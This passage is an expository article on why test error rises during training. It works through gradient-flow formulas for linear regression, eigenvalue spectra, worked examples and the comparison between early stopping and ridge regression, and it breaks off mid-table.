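# Why test error can rise during training: overfitting and early stopping in linear regression and two-layer networks

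## Regression, gradient descent and the test-error curve

In supervised learning, a computer fits a model to a set of examples, each an input paired with a label, so that the model can predict labels for new inputs. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from initial values for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on the examples. If the dataset is fixed and its labels contain random noise, error on new data often falls to a minimum and then rises, even though error on the examples keeps falling. Early stopping means ending training before the error on the examples has converged, ideally when error on new data is near its minimum.

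Practitioners were already using early stopping around 1990. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard trained speech-recognition networks until accuracy on separate test sentences stopped improving. Applied mathematicians had used early stopping on ill-posed linear equations since the 1970s, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) recount in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*.

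### The regression problem

Take n training samples. Each input x_i is a list of d numbers, and each label y_i is a single number:

y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i

Here f* is the target function and ε_i is label noise, a random draw with mean zero and variance σ² that the input does nothing to predict. A model f has to approximate f* from the samples alone. Its training error is the average squared error on the n samples used for training, (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))². Its test error is the expected squared error on a new sample from the same distribution. Putting the formula for the label into the test error and expanding the square gives

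test error = σ² + E[(f*(x) − f(x))²]

The cross term averages to zero because the noise in a new label is independent of the trained model. No model can remove the σ² term, so training can change only the rest, which is the excess test error. In the training error, the cross term does not average to zero, because the trained model depends on the particular ε_i in its training set. The model can therefore lower its training error below σ² by reproducing the noise.

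Some authors use "generalisation error" to mean the test error, while others use it to mean the gap between test and training error.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, let X be the n × d matrix of inputs and y the list of labels. Gradient descent on the mean loss (1/2n)·||y − Xw||², with step size η, repeats the update

w ← w + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw)

Now shrink η and take more steps, so that t = η × (number of steps) stays the same. The path of the weights approaches the solution of a differential equation:

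dw/dt = (1/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw)

This is gradient flow, and t is training time. A thousand steps of size 0.01 correspond to t = 10. Ali and colleagues bound the distance between the gradient descent and gradient flow paths when the step size η is below the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. For a given t, the bound is proportional to η.

Under gradient flow, training error cannot rise, because the loss changes at a rate of minus the squared length of its gradient. This guarantee holds only for small steps on a fixed dataset. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, construct a noise-free linear problem in which one pass over the data with a large constant step size brings test error close to zero but leaves training error higher than that of a model that always predicts zero.

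### Linear regression and the two-layer network

Linear regression is the simpler of the two model families. The target is usually linear, f*(x) = w*·x, and each of its d coefficients has variance s². If every input coordinate has unit variance, the signal contributes d·s² to the variance of a label and the noise contributes σ². The flow equation above has an exact solution because it splits into d separate equations, one for each eigenvector of XᵀX/n.

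A two-layer network computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x)

with the sum running over m hidden neurons. Neuron i takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own d first-layer weights w_i, and passes the result through a nonlinear activation function ψ. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second-layer weights a_i then combine the neurons' outputs. The number m is the network's width. There are md + m weights in all, so the ratio α = n/(md) is roughly the number of training samples per weight.

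Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, keep each w_i at length one, start it in a random direction, and give every a_i the same starting value a₀, the initial scale. If a₀ is large, the first-layer weights barely move and the network behaves almost like a linear model, whereas if a₀ is small, the weights can turn towards the few input directions on which the target depends. In the main case they study, the target is an unknown function of the input's projection onto a single direction, which the network has to learn.

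Both kinds of model can interpolate, meaning they fit every training label exactly, with zero training error. Linear regression can do this for generic inputs when d ≥ n. Two-layer networks can do it when α is small enough. In Montanari and Urbani's leading example, where α = 0.3, gradient flow ends at interpolation. If the labels are noisy, an interpolating model has fit the noise ε_i in every label along with the signal.

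Much of the exact theory uses the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while n/d stays fixed. In the classical limit, d stays fixed as n grows, so the estimated weights converge to the true ones and the effect of noise vanishes. In the proportional limit, noise still has an effect because the number of samples per input dimension doesn't grow, but random differences between datasets average out. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, therefore derived a formula for the whole error curve of a linear model, and it closely matched simulations with d = 300 and n = 150, 300 and 600. Montanari and Urbani take the same limit first and then let the width m grow with α fixed, which requires n/d to grow in proportion to m.

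### The shape of the curve

Advani and colleagues show the typical case for a linear model trained on noisy labels from small initial weights. Training error falls throughout. Test error falls to a minimum at the best stopping time t*, then rises towards a higher plateau, always staying above its floor of σ². The usual explanation, summarised by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, is that training first learns the structure that examples share and only later fits the labels that the inputs cannot predict.

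Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. Morgan and Bourlard trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to classify 64 noisy patterns into 16 classes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on those patterns rose from 47.2% to 91.1%, while its accuracy on a second, independently perturbed copy fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. They measured classification accuracy rather than squared error, so this result is similar to the squared-error curve but not directly comparable. In Montanari and Urbani's wide networks, the test error falls early, hardly changes for a long time while the second-layer weights grow, and then rises.

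Under gradient flow, the weights move against the gradient of the training loss, so by the chain rule the test error changes at a rate proportional to minus the inner product of the training and test gradients. While this inner product is positive, training lowers both errors. At the turning point t*, the two gradients are perpendicular. After t*, the inner product is negative, so reducing the training loss further increases the test error.

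Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, derived this condition for the practical case where error on a held-out validation set stands in for the test error. Validation error can be a poor substitute. With one fixed training set of 20 samples, Dodier drew 1,000 validation sets of 20 samples each. The validation error reached its minimum partway along the training path in 701 cases, rose from the start in 288, and never rose in 11. The best stopping time t* depends on the training path and the data distribution, and with real data we can only estimate it.

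Test error does not always rise during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to a fifth of the images in a training set and found that their larger, deeper networks performed best after fitting all of the random labels.

### Overtraining and overfitting

Morgan and Bourlard began from the accepted view that a model with too many parameters for its data predicts badly, however long it is trained. Advani and Saxe (2017), in the preprint of *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, separated the effect of model size from that of training time. They used "overtraining" for the rise in test error as training continues past the minimum, and tested for overfitting by checking whether larger models do worse even when each one stops training at the time that minimizes its test error.

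In their simulations, making a network too large raised test error only when it was also trained too long. A network with 30 hidden neurons generated 300 noisy samples, and student networks with between 1 and 16,326 hidden neurons learned from them by adjusting only their second-layer weights. When each student was stopped at its best time, test error kept falling as the students got larger, up to the largest, which had 54 times as many neurons as there were samples. Training a student past its best time raised test error, most of all in students with about as many neurons as samples. When training continued much longer, the student with the lowest test error had only about 60 neurons.

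From here on, we use "overfitting" more broadly to mean fitting the label noise of the particular training sample in a way that raises test error, whatever the cause. Overtraining is overfitting that develops as training continues.

### Why the rise needs reused samples

If every gradient step used a fresh sample, the current weights would be independent of that sample, so the gradient averaged over all possible samples would equal the gradient of the test loss. Each step would therefore be an unbiased step down the test loss. Advani and Saxe conclude that overtraining is impossible in this setting. The conclusion requires small steps, because an unbiased step can still be noisy enough to raise the test loss.

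On a fixed dataset the argument fails after the first use of each sample. For a linear target the gradient of the mean loss is

(1/n) XᵀX (w − w*) − (1/n) Σ ε_i x_i

The first part moves the weights towards the true coefficients w*. The second part comes from random noise in the particular sample, and its length is about σ√(d/n) when the inputs have unit variance. It is the same vector at every step, so its effect accumulates. If each step used a fresh sample, its direction would vary and its effect would average out.

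Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small batch, and in practice it usually makes many passes over one dataset. Advani and Saxe treat it as equivalent to full-batch training when it makes many passes with small steps. The first pass resembles the fresh-sample case, and Montanari and Urbani note that the gap between training and test error is negligible during this pass under weak assumptions.

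Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can overfit as early as its second pass over the training data. With a step size of order 1/√n, one pass gives an excess test loss of order 1/√n, the best possible rate for the convex problems they consider. On some of those problems, a second pass raises the excess to a constant that does not shrink as n grows. This is a worst-case result that uses a specially designed loss function with kinks, in a dimension proportional to n. The squared loss is smooth, and they leave the smooth case open, so the theorem does not predict what happens in regression.

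Repeated passes over the data are necessary for test error to rise, but they can also speed up learning. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), for some targets a network that sees the same batch again can find the relevant input directions in two steps, while training on fresh batches takes a number of steps that grows without limit as the input dimension d grows.

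### Units of training time

Papers define training time t differently, and the differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. Some use the gradient of the summed loss, others use the gradient of the mean, and others rescale the mean by a ratio such as n/d. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) also observe overfitting during training in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, where they multiply the gradient of the mean loss by d. Here we use the time scale of Ali and colleagues, gradient flow on (1/2n)·||y − Xw||² with inputs of unit variance.

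| Source | What drives the weights | Mean-loss time for one unit of the source's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | gradient of the mean loss | 1 |
| Dodier | gradient of the summed loss | n |
| Advani and colleagues | gradient of the summed loss, inputs of variance 1/d, time in units of a constant τ | n/d |
| Montanari and Urbani | gradient of the mean loss times n/d | n/d |
| Martin and colleagues | gradient of the mean loss times d | d |

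If the best stopping time is constant in summed-loss time, it grows in proportion to n in mean-loss time, so "more data means longer training" can be true in one paper and false in another that describes the same experiment. For two-layer networks, the conversion also depends on the width m, because n/d = αm. At fixed α, one unit of Montanari and Urbani's time corresponds to more mean-loss time in a wider network. Times below are in mean-loss time wherever a conversion is possible.

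## How linear regression fits noise late in training

In linear regression, the excess test error is the sum of two terms. The error from signal the model has not yet learned shrinks during training, while the error from label noise it has fit grows. Under gradient flow, both terms have exact formulas.

### One equation for each mode

Take isotropic inputs, meaning inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and start from zero weights. For these inputs the excess test error equals ‖w − w*‖², the squared distance between the learned and the true coefficients. Write Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance matrix. With the gradient split into its signal and noise parts, and ε standing for the list of all n noise draws, the flow equation is

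dw/dt = Σ̂(w* − w) + (1/n) Xᵀε

The matrix Σ̂ is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Each one is a mode, and its eigenvalue λ is the average squared projection of the training inputs onto it, so λ is large when the training inputs vary a lot along that mode.

Let c be the component of w along one mode, c* the component of w*, and g the component of the noise vector (1/n) Xᵀε. Multiplying an eigenvector by Σ̂ only rescales it by λ, so the modes do not affect each other, and each obeys

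dc/dt = λ(c* − c) + g

Starting from c = 0, a mode with λ > 0 follows

c(t) = (c* + g/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The weight therefore moves towards c* + g/λ rather than c*, and it covers the distance at a speed set by λ. Its error at time t is

c* − c(t) = c* e^(−λt) − (g/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

To get the expected squared error, note that g is a weighted sum of the n noise draws, with variance σ²λ/n. The noise is independent of the true coefficients, so the cross term averages to zero. The true coefficient c* has variance s², which leaves

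E[(c* − c(t))²] = s² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(nλ))(1 − e^(−λt))²

Ali and colleagues prove this formula for any fixed inputs. Advani and Saxe derive it in units that make every eigenvalue n/d times as large. Summing over all d modes gives the excess test error.

During training, the signal term, s² e^(−2λt), decays from s² to zero, while the noise term grows from zero towards σ²/(nλ). For small t, the signal term falls in proportion to t and the noise term grows only in proportion to t², so training always reduces test error at first.

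The final noise error in a mode is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue λ. If the training inputs barely vary along a direction, the model needs a large weight on that direction to fit even a small pattern in the label noise. This large weight causes large prediction errors on new inputs that vary normally along the same direction. Modes with small λ also learn slowly, because a mode's learning speed is λ. These modes therefore add the most noise error and add it last, so stopping early can avoid most of it.

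### Why the error must rise after its minimum

Write E for the final error σ²/(nλ) of a mode and u for e^(−λt), which falls from 1 to 0 during training. The mode's expected error is s²u² + E(1 − u)². Late in training u is small, and the error is approximately E(1 − 2u), which is below E. The mode therefore approaches its final error from below. Its lowest error along the way is

s²E/(s² + E)

which is smaller than both the starting error s² and the final error E.

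The error in every mode with a positive eigenvalue approaches its final value from below, and a mode with eigenvalue zero contributes a constant. The total error therefore also approaches its final value from below, so it reaches its minimum at a finite time. This holds for any positive σ², however small, but the rise after the minimum can be tiny. For a single mode, the rise equals E²/(s² + E), so it shrinks in proportion to σ⁴ when the noise is weak.

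When σ² = 0, the noise term vanishes and only the decaying signal term remains, so the test error falls throughout training. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) confirms this for the linear model.

The argument holds on average over the noise, but a single mode on one dataset can be an exception. Suppose c* is positive and the noise moves the end point c* + g/λ to between 0 and c*. The weight then increases towards that end point without passing c*, so its error only falls. The error rises if the noise moves the end point above c* or below 0. With many modes, these cases average out.

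The result does not require infinitely small steps. In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) solve gradient descent with any sequence of step sizes η_k. In their solution, the product of the factors (1 − η_k λ) replaces e^(−λt). If the steps are small enough for this product to keep shrinking, the signal error falls and the noise error grows, as before. They prove that early stopping helps for data with any spectrum of eigenvalues under many common step-size schedules, and identify other schedules under which it does not.

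### A worked example with three modes

With n = 50, s² = 1 and σ² = 10, consider three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each mode starts with an error of 1, for a total of 3. A mode's final error is 0.2/λ, so the three modes end with errors of 0.2, 2 and 20.

| Eigenvalue | Unlearned signal, t = 4 | Absorbed noise, t = 4 | Excess error, t = 4 | Excess error, t = 20 | Excess error, t = 100 | Excess error at convergence |
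|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 1.514 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.923 | 0.031 | 0.954 | 1.327 | 8.127 | 20 |
| Sum | 1.373 | 0.441 | 1.814 | 3.041 | 10.327 | 22.2 |

The total reaches its minimum of about 1.81 near t = 4. By then the model has learned almost all of the first mode's weight, about a third of the second's and 4% of the third's. By t = 20 the total has risen back to about its starting value, and at convergence it is 22.2, with 90% of it from the smallest eigenvalue.

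Learning the third mode could reduce its error only slightly, from 1 with its weight at zero to 0.952 at the best stopping time for that mode alone. In general, a mode ends up with a larger error than it started with if σ²/(nλ) exceeds s², which here means any eigenvalue below 0.2.

Between t = 4 and convergence, the training error falls by only 0.33 while the test error rises by 20.4. Each mode contributes (λs² + σ²/n) e^(−2λt) to the expected training error, and the noise that three weights cannot fit contributes a constant 9.4. The training error is therefore 11.11 at the start, 9.73 at t = 4 and 9.40 at convergence.

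This example assumes that new inputs have unit variance in all three directions, although the training inputs hardly vary in two of them. If new inputs varied as little as the training inputs do, each mode's error would be multiplied by its λ, and the total would rise only from 0.27 at t = 4 to 0.6 at convergence, a much smaller increase than in the example. Most of the increase in the example therefore comes from directions that are nearly constant in the training sample but vary more in the population.

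Directions with small eigenvalues appear by chance when the dimension d is comparable to the number of samples n. Fifty isotropic samples in three dimensions would not produce them, because all three eigenvalues would be close to 1.

### The eigenvalues in the proportional limit

In the proportional limit, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ for isotropic inputs settle into a fixed distribution, which Marchenko and Pastur found in 1967. Its density is

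ρ(λ) = (n/d) √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ)

between the edges λ₋ = (1 − √(d/n))² and λ₊ = (1 + √(d/n))². If n is smaller than d, this density covers only a fraction n/d of the eigenvalues, and the rest are exactly zero.

Averaging the mode formula over this distribution gives the excess test error at any time:

∫ ρ(λ) [ d·s² e^(−2λt) + (d/n)(σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))² ] dλ

Here d·s² stays fixed as d grows, and d·s²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

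The theorem of Ali and colleagues needs only independent input coordinates with mean zero and unit variance, so the inputs do not have to be Gaussian. They compared Gaussian inputs with heavy-tailed inputs (Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom) and two-valued inputs, using 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions and 500 samples in 1,000 dimensions, and found broadly similar results. In the Gaussian case with 500 samples, the simulated curve was indistinguishable from the limiting curve.

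### Why the rise is worst at n = d

A mode has a small eigenvalue if its direction is nearly perpendicular to every training input. If n is much larger than d, the inputs point in so many directions that no such mode exists, and all the eigenvalues are close to 1.

If n is smaller than d, d − n directions are perpendicular to all the inputs and have eigenvalue zero. The other n eigenvalues are the same as those of XXᵀ/n, the matrix of inner products between samples, divided by n. When d is much larger than n, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and have squared length close to d, so these n eigenvalues are all close to d/n, well above zero.

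At n = d the lower edge λ₋ is zero. The eigenvalue density grows like 1/√λ near zero, so many modes have tiny positive eigenvalues, and each can absorb a lot of noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the spike in error when a model can just interpolate the training data to the inverses of these small eigenvalues.

The error at convergence follows from setting t to infinity. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain, in the notation used here,

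- for n > d: σ² d/(n − d)
- for n < d: d·s² (1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n)

Both noise terms diverge as n approaches d. The term d·s² (1 − n/d) is signal that the model never learns because it lies in directions orthogonal to every training input. A random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, so on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the signal is not learned.

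With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, scaled so that d·s² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| n/d | Nonzero eigenvalues | Excess test error before training | Lowest excess test error | Excess test error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.17 to 5.83 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0.37 | no finite limit |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Advani and Saxe confirmed their formula in simulations with 300 inputs, Gaussian data, zero initial weights and 20 trials. In a separate calculation, they plotted test error against n/d at five training times and found a clear spike at n/d = 1.

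At n = d, the error from fitting noise grows as about 0.66 σ²√t late in training. By time t the model has fit most of the noise in modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t. The modes near that boundary each have an error proportional to t and make up a share of all modes proportional to 1/√t, so their combined contribution is proportional to √t. Working out the integral gives the coefficient of 0.66. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the excess test error passes its untrained value of 1 at about t = 63 and keeps growing. In a finite dataset the smallest eigenvalue is positive, typically of order 1/n², so the growth eventually ends, but only after a very long time and at a very high error.

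More data can also make a fully trained model worse. In the same setting, raising n/d from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the excess test error at convergence from 0.70 to 1.9. The extra samples give more information about the signal, but they also narrow the gap in the spectrum. With optimal early stopping, the error instead falls as n/d increases, from 0.63 to 0.37 to 0.15 in the cases tabulated above.

### Frozen directions and large initial weights

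A mode with eigenvalue zero also has g = 0, so dc/dt = 0 and its weight never changes. Advani and Saxe call the space of such directions the frozen subspace. Individual weights usually change during training because each one combines several modes, so the frozen directions only become visible after the weights are rotated into the eigenvectors of Σ̂.

Frozen directions cannot absorb noise, so they contribute nothing to the rise in test error. They do preserve whatever the initial weights put there. If the initial weights are random, independent of the true coefficients and of variance s₀², the signal term of a mode becomes (s² + s₀²) e^(−2λt). For λ > 0 the influence of the initial weights fades, and for λ = 0 it is permanent. When n is below d, the error at convergence is therefore

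d(s² + s₀²)(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n)

With n/d = 1/2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 again, but initial weights as large as the true ones, the excess test error at convergence is 1.2 instead of the 0.70 reached from zero weights. This is worse than always predicting zero. With n/d = 2, the error is 0.20 whatever the initial weights were, because training eventually removes their effect from every mode.

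Early stopping does not fix this. It keeps the weights close to where they started, which helps only if they started near zero. Advani and Saxe estimated the effect by using the best ridge regression as a stand-in for the best-stopped model. When noise is weak, the excess test error they obtain is proportional to s² + s₀² when n < d and to the square root of that sum when n = d. When n > d, it does not depend on the initial weights.

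When n = d, almost no direction is exactly frozen, but many modes learn very slowly. A mode takes time of order 1/λ to lose the influence of its initial weight, and for many modes λ is so small that training must stop before this happens, because otherwise the other modes would fit too much noise.

### Inputs with unequal variances

With isotropic inputs, the eigenvalues differ only because the sample is finite. In real data, the inputs vary much more along some directions than others, so the learning speeds differ even when n is large.

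Test error can fall, rise and fall again during training. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, study linear regression in which one group of input directions has a much larger variance than the other. The model learns the high-variance group quickly, and its error on that group follows the usual U shape. While this error is rising, the model begins to learn the low-variance group, which can reduce test error by more than fitting noise in the high-variance group increases it. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) gives the full time course of the error for a wide class of Gaussian inputs and shows how to construct examples with several descents. In such cases, stopping when the error first rises can miss a lower minimum later in training.

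Test error can also rise without label noise when the inputs have unequal variances. Bordelon and Pehlevan analyse inputs whose variances fall into widely separated groups. At a given sample size and training time, the model is learning one group, and the part of the target that depends on lower-variance groups acts as noise. Test error therefore has a minimum at a finite training time, as it would with noisy labels.

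### A signal that is visible only for a while

Noise fitted late in training can raise the test error and also hide a signal that was clear in earlier weights. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) constructs a linear model in which the signal is hidden this way.

Their model predicts d outputs from d inputs, so the weights form a d × d matrix A. The true weight matrix is θvvᵀ, where v is a fixed unit vector and θ is the strength of the signal. Each output is therefore a multiple of the input's projection onto v, plus noise. The initial weights are random and symmetric, with entries of size 1/√d. The input matrix X has one column per sample, and the eigenvalues of XXᵀ take only two values. In the main example, half are 1 and half are 0.01. With this scaling of X, one unit of time in this model equals one unit of mean-loss time.

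The model learns the fast half of the directions in a time of order 1 and the slow half in a time of order 100. The noise in the trained weights ends up with 100 times as much variance in a slow direction as in a fast one, in line with the factor 1/λ in the mode formula.

Coeurdoux and colleagues track the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix A + Aᵀ. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues, called the bulk. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector overlaps measurably with v. One could then approximately recover the signal direction from the weights alone. Random-matrix theorists call this separation the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

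To state the condition, let B be the noise part of A + Aᵀ at time t, including what is left of the initial weights. Let v_t = (I − e^(−tXXᵀ))v be the part of v that the model has learned by time t. For a number ξ outside the bulk, define G = (ξI − B)⁻¹ and the three quantities

p = v·Gv, q = v·Gv_t, r = v_t·Gv_t

The matrix A + Aᵀ has a separate eigenvalue at ξ if and only if

(1 − θq)² = θ² p r

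Coeurdoux and colleagues prove this and turn it into a threshold on the signal strength. With p, q and r evaluated at the upper edge of the bulk, a separate eigenvalue exists at time t if θ is greater than

θ_c(t) = 1/(q + √(pr))

The threshold θ_c(t) is infinite at the start of training because the model has learned nothing. If all input directions have equal or nearly equal variance, the threshold then falls steadily to a final value. A signal above that value eventually separates from the bulk and stays separate, while a signal below it never does.

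When the variances are very unequal, the threshold falls as the signal emerges in the fast directions, then rises as noise accumulates in the slow ones. For signals of intermediate strength, the eigenvalue can therefore separate from the bulk at a time t₁ and return to it at a later time t₂. The overlap with v rises to a maximum between these times and then falls. The signal direction is not visible in the spectrum before t₁ or after t₂.

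Coeurdoux and colleagues state this classification as a conjecture because they have not proved that the threshold has at most one minimum for all parameter values. They do prove that the threshold falls steadily when the variances are nearly equal. Their simulations with n = d = 500 agree with the calculated bulk. At θ = 6, the eigenvalue separates at intermediate times and later disappears.

When n is below d, the random initial weights along the frozen directions never decay, so they permanently widen the bulk. The weakest signal that is ever detectable during training rises from θ = 1.69 at n/d = 1 to about 41 at n/d = 0.01. For a fixed θ, the period when the signal is detectable shrinks as n/d falls and eventually disappears.

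Test error can rise without an eigenvalue disappearing. In the equal-variance case, once a signal is visible it stays visible, but the test error still rises after its minimum whenever the labels are noisy. The time of greatest overlap may also differ from the time of lowest test error, and Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two open.

The effect also occurs with more than two variances. With 400 input directions whose scales followed a power law between 0.1 and 5, signals of strength 1 or less never appeared, signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a limited time, and a signal of strength 10 remained visible. The effect also occurred in a small two-layer network with a tanh activation, where eigenvalues separated from the bulk in both layers at about t = 0.5 and were no longer separate by t = 20. In a one-layer attention model, however, one weight matrix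 developed separate eigenvalues whose eigenvectors overlapped with v no more than random vectors would, so a separate eigenvalue alone does not prove that a network has learned the signal.

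## Early stopping compared with ridge regression

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, holds back the same noise-prone modes as early stopping, but it does so by minimising the training loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

(1/2n)·||y − Xw||² + (κ/2)·||w||²

A larger penalty κ ≥ 0 gives smaller weights. Ridge regression is explicit regularisation because the penalty appears in the loss. Early stopping is implicit regularisation because the loss has no penalty, but the weights stay small since they start at zero and have little time to grow.

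### How each method shrinks a mode

Without a penalty, a mode's weight converges to c* + g/λ. With the penalty, the gradient in that mode is zero when λ(c* − c) + g = κc. Solving for c gives

c = λ/(λ + κ) · (c* + g/λ)

Gradient flow stopped at time t gives

c(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) · (c* + g/λ)

Both methods therefore multiply the same end point by a fraction between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. The fraction moves from near 0 to near 1 around λ = κ for ridge regression and around λ = 1/t for early stopping, so a natural way to match them is to set κ = 1/t. Both fractions then depend only on λt.

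| λt | Fraction learned, stopping | Fraction learned, ridge | Stopping divided by ridge | Penalty for an exact match, times t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 1.05 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 1.18 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 1.26 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 1.30 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.833 | 1.19 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.10 | 0.0005 |

Early stopping separates strong modes from weak ones more sharply than ridge regression does. At λt = 10, early stopping has learned almost all of a mode, while ridge regression still shrinks it by 9%.

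The last column comes from setting the two fractions equal, which requires a penalty of λ/(e^(λt) − 1). This penalty depends on λ, so no single penalty reproduces a stopped model unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow at time t solves a least-squares problem with exactly this penalty on each mode. The penalty is about 1/t for the weakest modes and almost zero for the strongest.

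Sonthalia and colleagues extend the equivalence to gradient descent with almost any sequence of step sizes. They also prove a converse, that one step of gradient descent reaches the ridge solution if each mode has its own step size, 1/(λ + κ). Gradient flow reaches it too if each mode stops at its own time, ln(1 + λ/κ)/λ, which is shorter for modes with larger eigenvalues.

These penalties also correspond to assumptions about the true coefficients. For normally distributed noise and coefficients, the estimate with the lowest expected error penalises each mode by σ²/n divided by the variance of its coefficient. Ridge regression uses one penalty for all modes, so it is the best estimate when every coefficient has the same variance. Early stopping is the best estimate when the variance is (σ²/n)(e^(λt) − 1)/λ, which increases with λ. In the three-mode example above, stopping at t = 4 would be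 ideal for coefficients with variances of 10.7, 0.98 and 0.82, but the example gave all three a variance of 1. So early stopping suits targets that depend mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

### The 1.69 bound

In simulations published in 2004, Friedman and Popescu found that early stopping and ridge regression produce similar sequences of models, but they did not explain why. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013), Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu partly explained the similarity for kernel regression, a form of linear regression on a large fixed set of nonlinear features. Their rule for choosing a stopping time has the same form as the rule for choosing a ridge penalty, with the sum of the step sizes in place of the inverse penalty. For several common kernels, both methods achieve the best possible worst-case error rate.

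Ali and colleagues prove that, at every time t, the expected squared distance between the coefficients learned by gradient flow and the true coefficients is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression with κ = 1/t. For isotropic inputs, this expected squared distance is the excess test error. The theorem holds for any fixed set of inputs and any true coefficients, provided that the labels are linear in the inputs plus uncorrelated noise with variance σ², and that gradient flow starts from zero weights.

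The proof compares the two methods one mode at a time, with x = λt:

- **Signal.** Early stopping leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the true coefficient unlearned and ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + x). Since e^x ≥ 1 + x, early stopping never leaves more.
- **Noise.** Early stopping learns at most 1.2985 times as large a fraction of the mode as ridge regression does, with the maximum near x = 1.79. The noise error depends on the square of this fraction, so it is at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times as large.

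Each part of the error is therefore at most 1.6862 times its ridge counterpart, and so is the sum over modes.

The bound limits how much worse early stopping can be than ridge regression, but not the reverse. At λt = 10, the squared signal left unlearned is 1/121 of the original for ridge regression and about two billionths for early stopping.

The proof also covers prediction error on the training inputs, but it does not directly extend to test error when the input directions have unequal variances. Test error then weights each direction by its population variance, and the population's eigenvectors differ from the sample's, so the modes no longer contribute separately. Ali and colleagues prove the factor of 1.69 for test error only on average over random coefficients with equal variance in every direction. They left open whether it holds for every fixed target.

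The two error curves can be much closer than the bound guarantees. In a simulation with 500 samples, 1,000 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the error of gradient flow was at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression with κ = 1/t. When Ali and colleagues instead compared models whose weight vectors had the same length, the ratio never exceeded 1.005. They have no theory that explains this closer match.

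### The best stopped model against the best ridge model

Matching κ to 1/t does not show which method is better when each is tuned. Suppose that every true coefficient has the same variance s², as in the earlier calculations. If a model learns a fraction f of a mode's end point, its expected error in that mode is

s²(1 − f)² + (σ²/(nλ)) f²

This is lowest at f = λ/(λ + κ*), where κ* = σ²/(n·s²). Ridge regression with penalty κ* learns exactly this fraction in every mode. Gradient flow reaches the best fraction at different times for modes with different eigenvalues, so no single stopping time is right for all of them. Tuned ridge regression therefore has lower average error unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, in which case the two methods tie. Stark and Steinberger (2025) prove in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* that gradient descent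 with finite steps also never matches the best ridge model, except in trivial cases.

In the three-mode example, κ* is 0.2 and the ridge errors are 0.167, 0.667 and 0.952, for a total of 1.79. The best early-stopped model has a total error of 1.81, about 1.6% higher. To match ridge regression, the three modes would have to stop at t = 1.8, 4.1 and 4.9. Stopping them all near t = 4 trains the first mode too long and the third too briefly.

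Ali and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the lowest error from early stopping is at most 1.2147 times the lowest error from ridge regression, for any set of inputs. They get this bound by stopping at t = 1/κ*, which is usually not the best time, so the true gap tends to be smaller. In their simulation it was 0.36%.

The proportional limit shows where the gap is largest. With isotropic inputs, d·s² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, as in the previous section, the formulas give these values:

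| n/d | Lowest excess test error, stopping | Lowest excess test error, ridge | Extra error from stopping |
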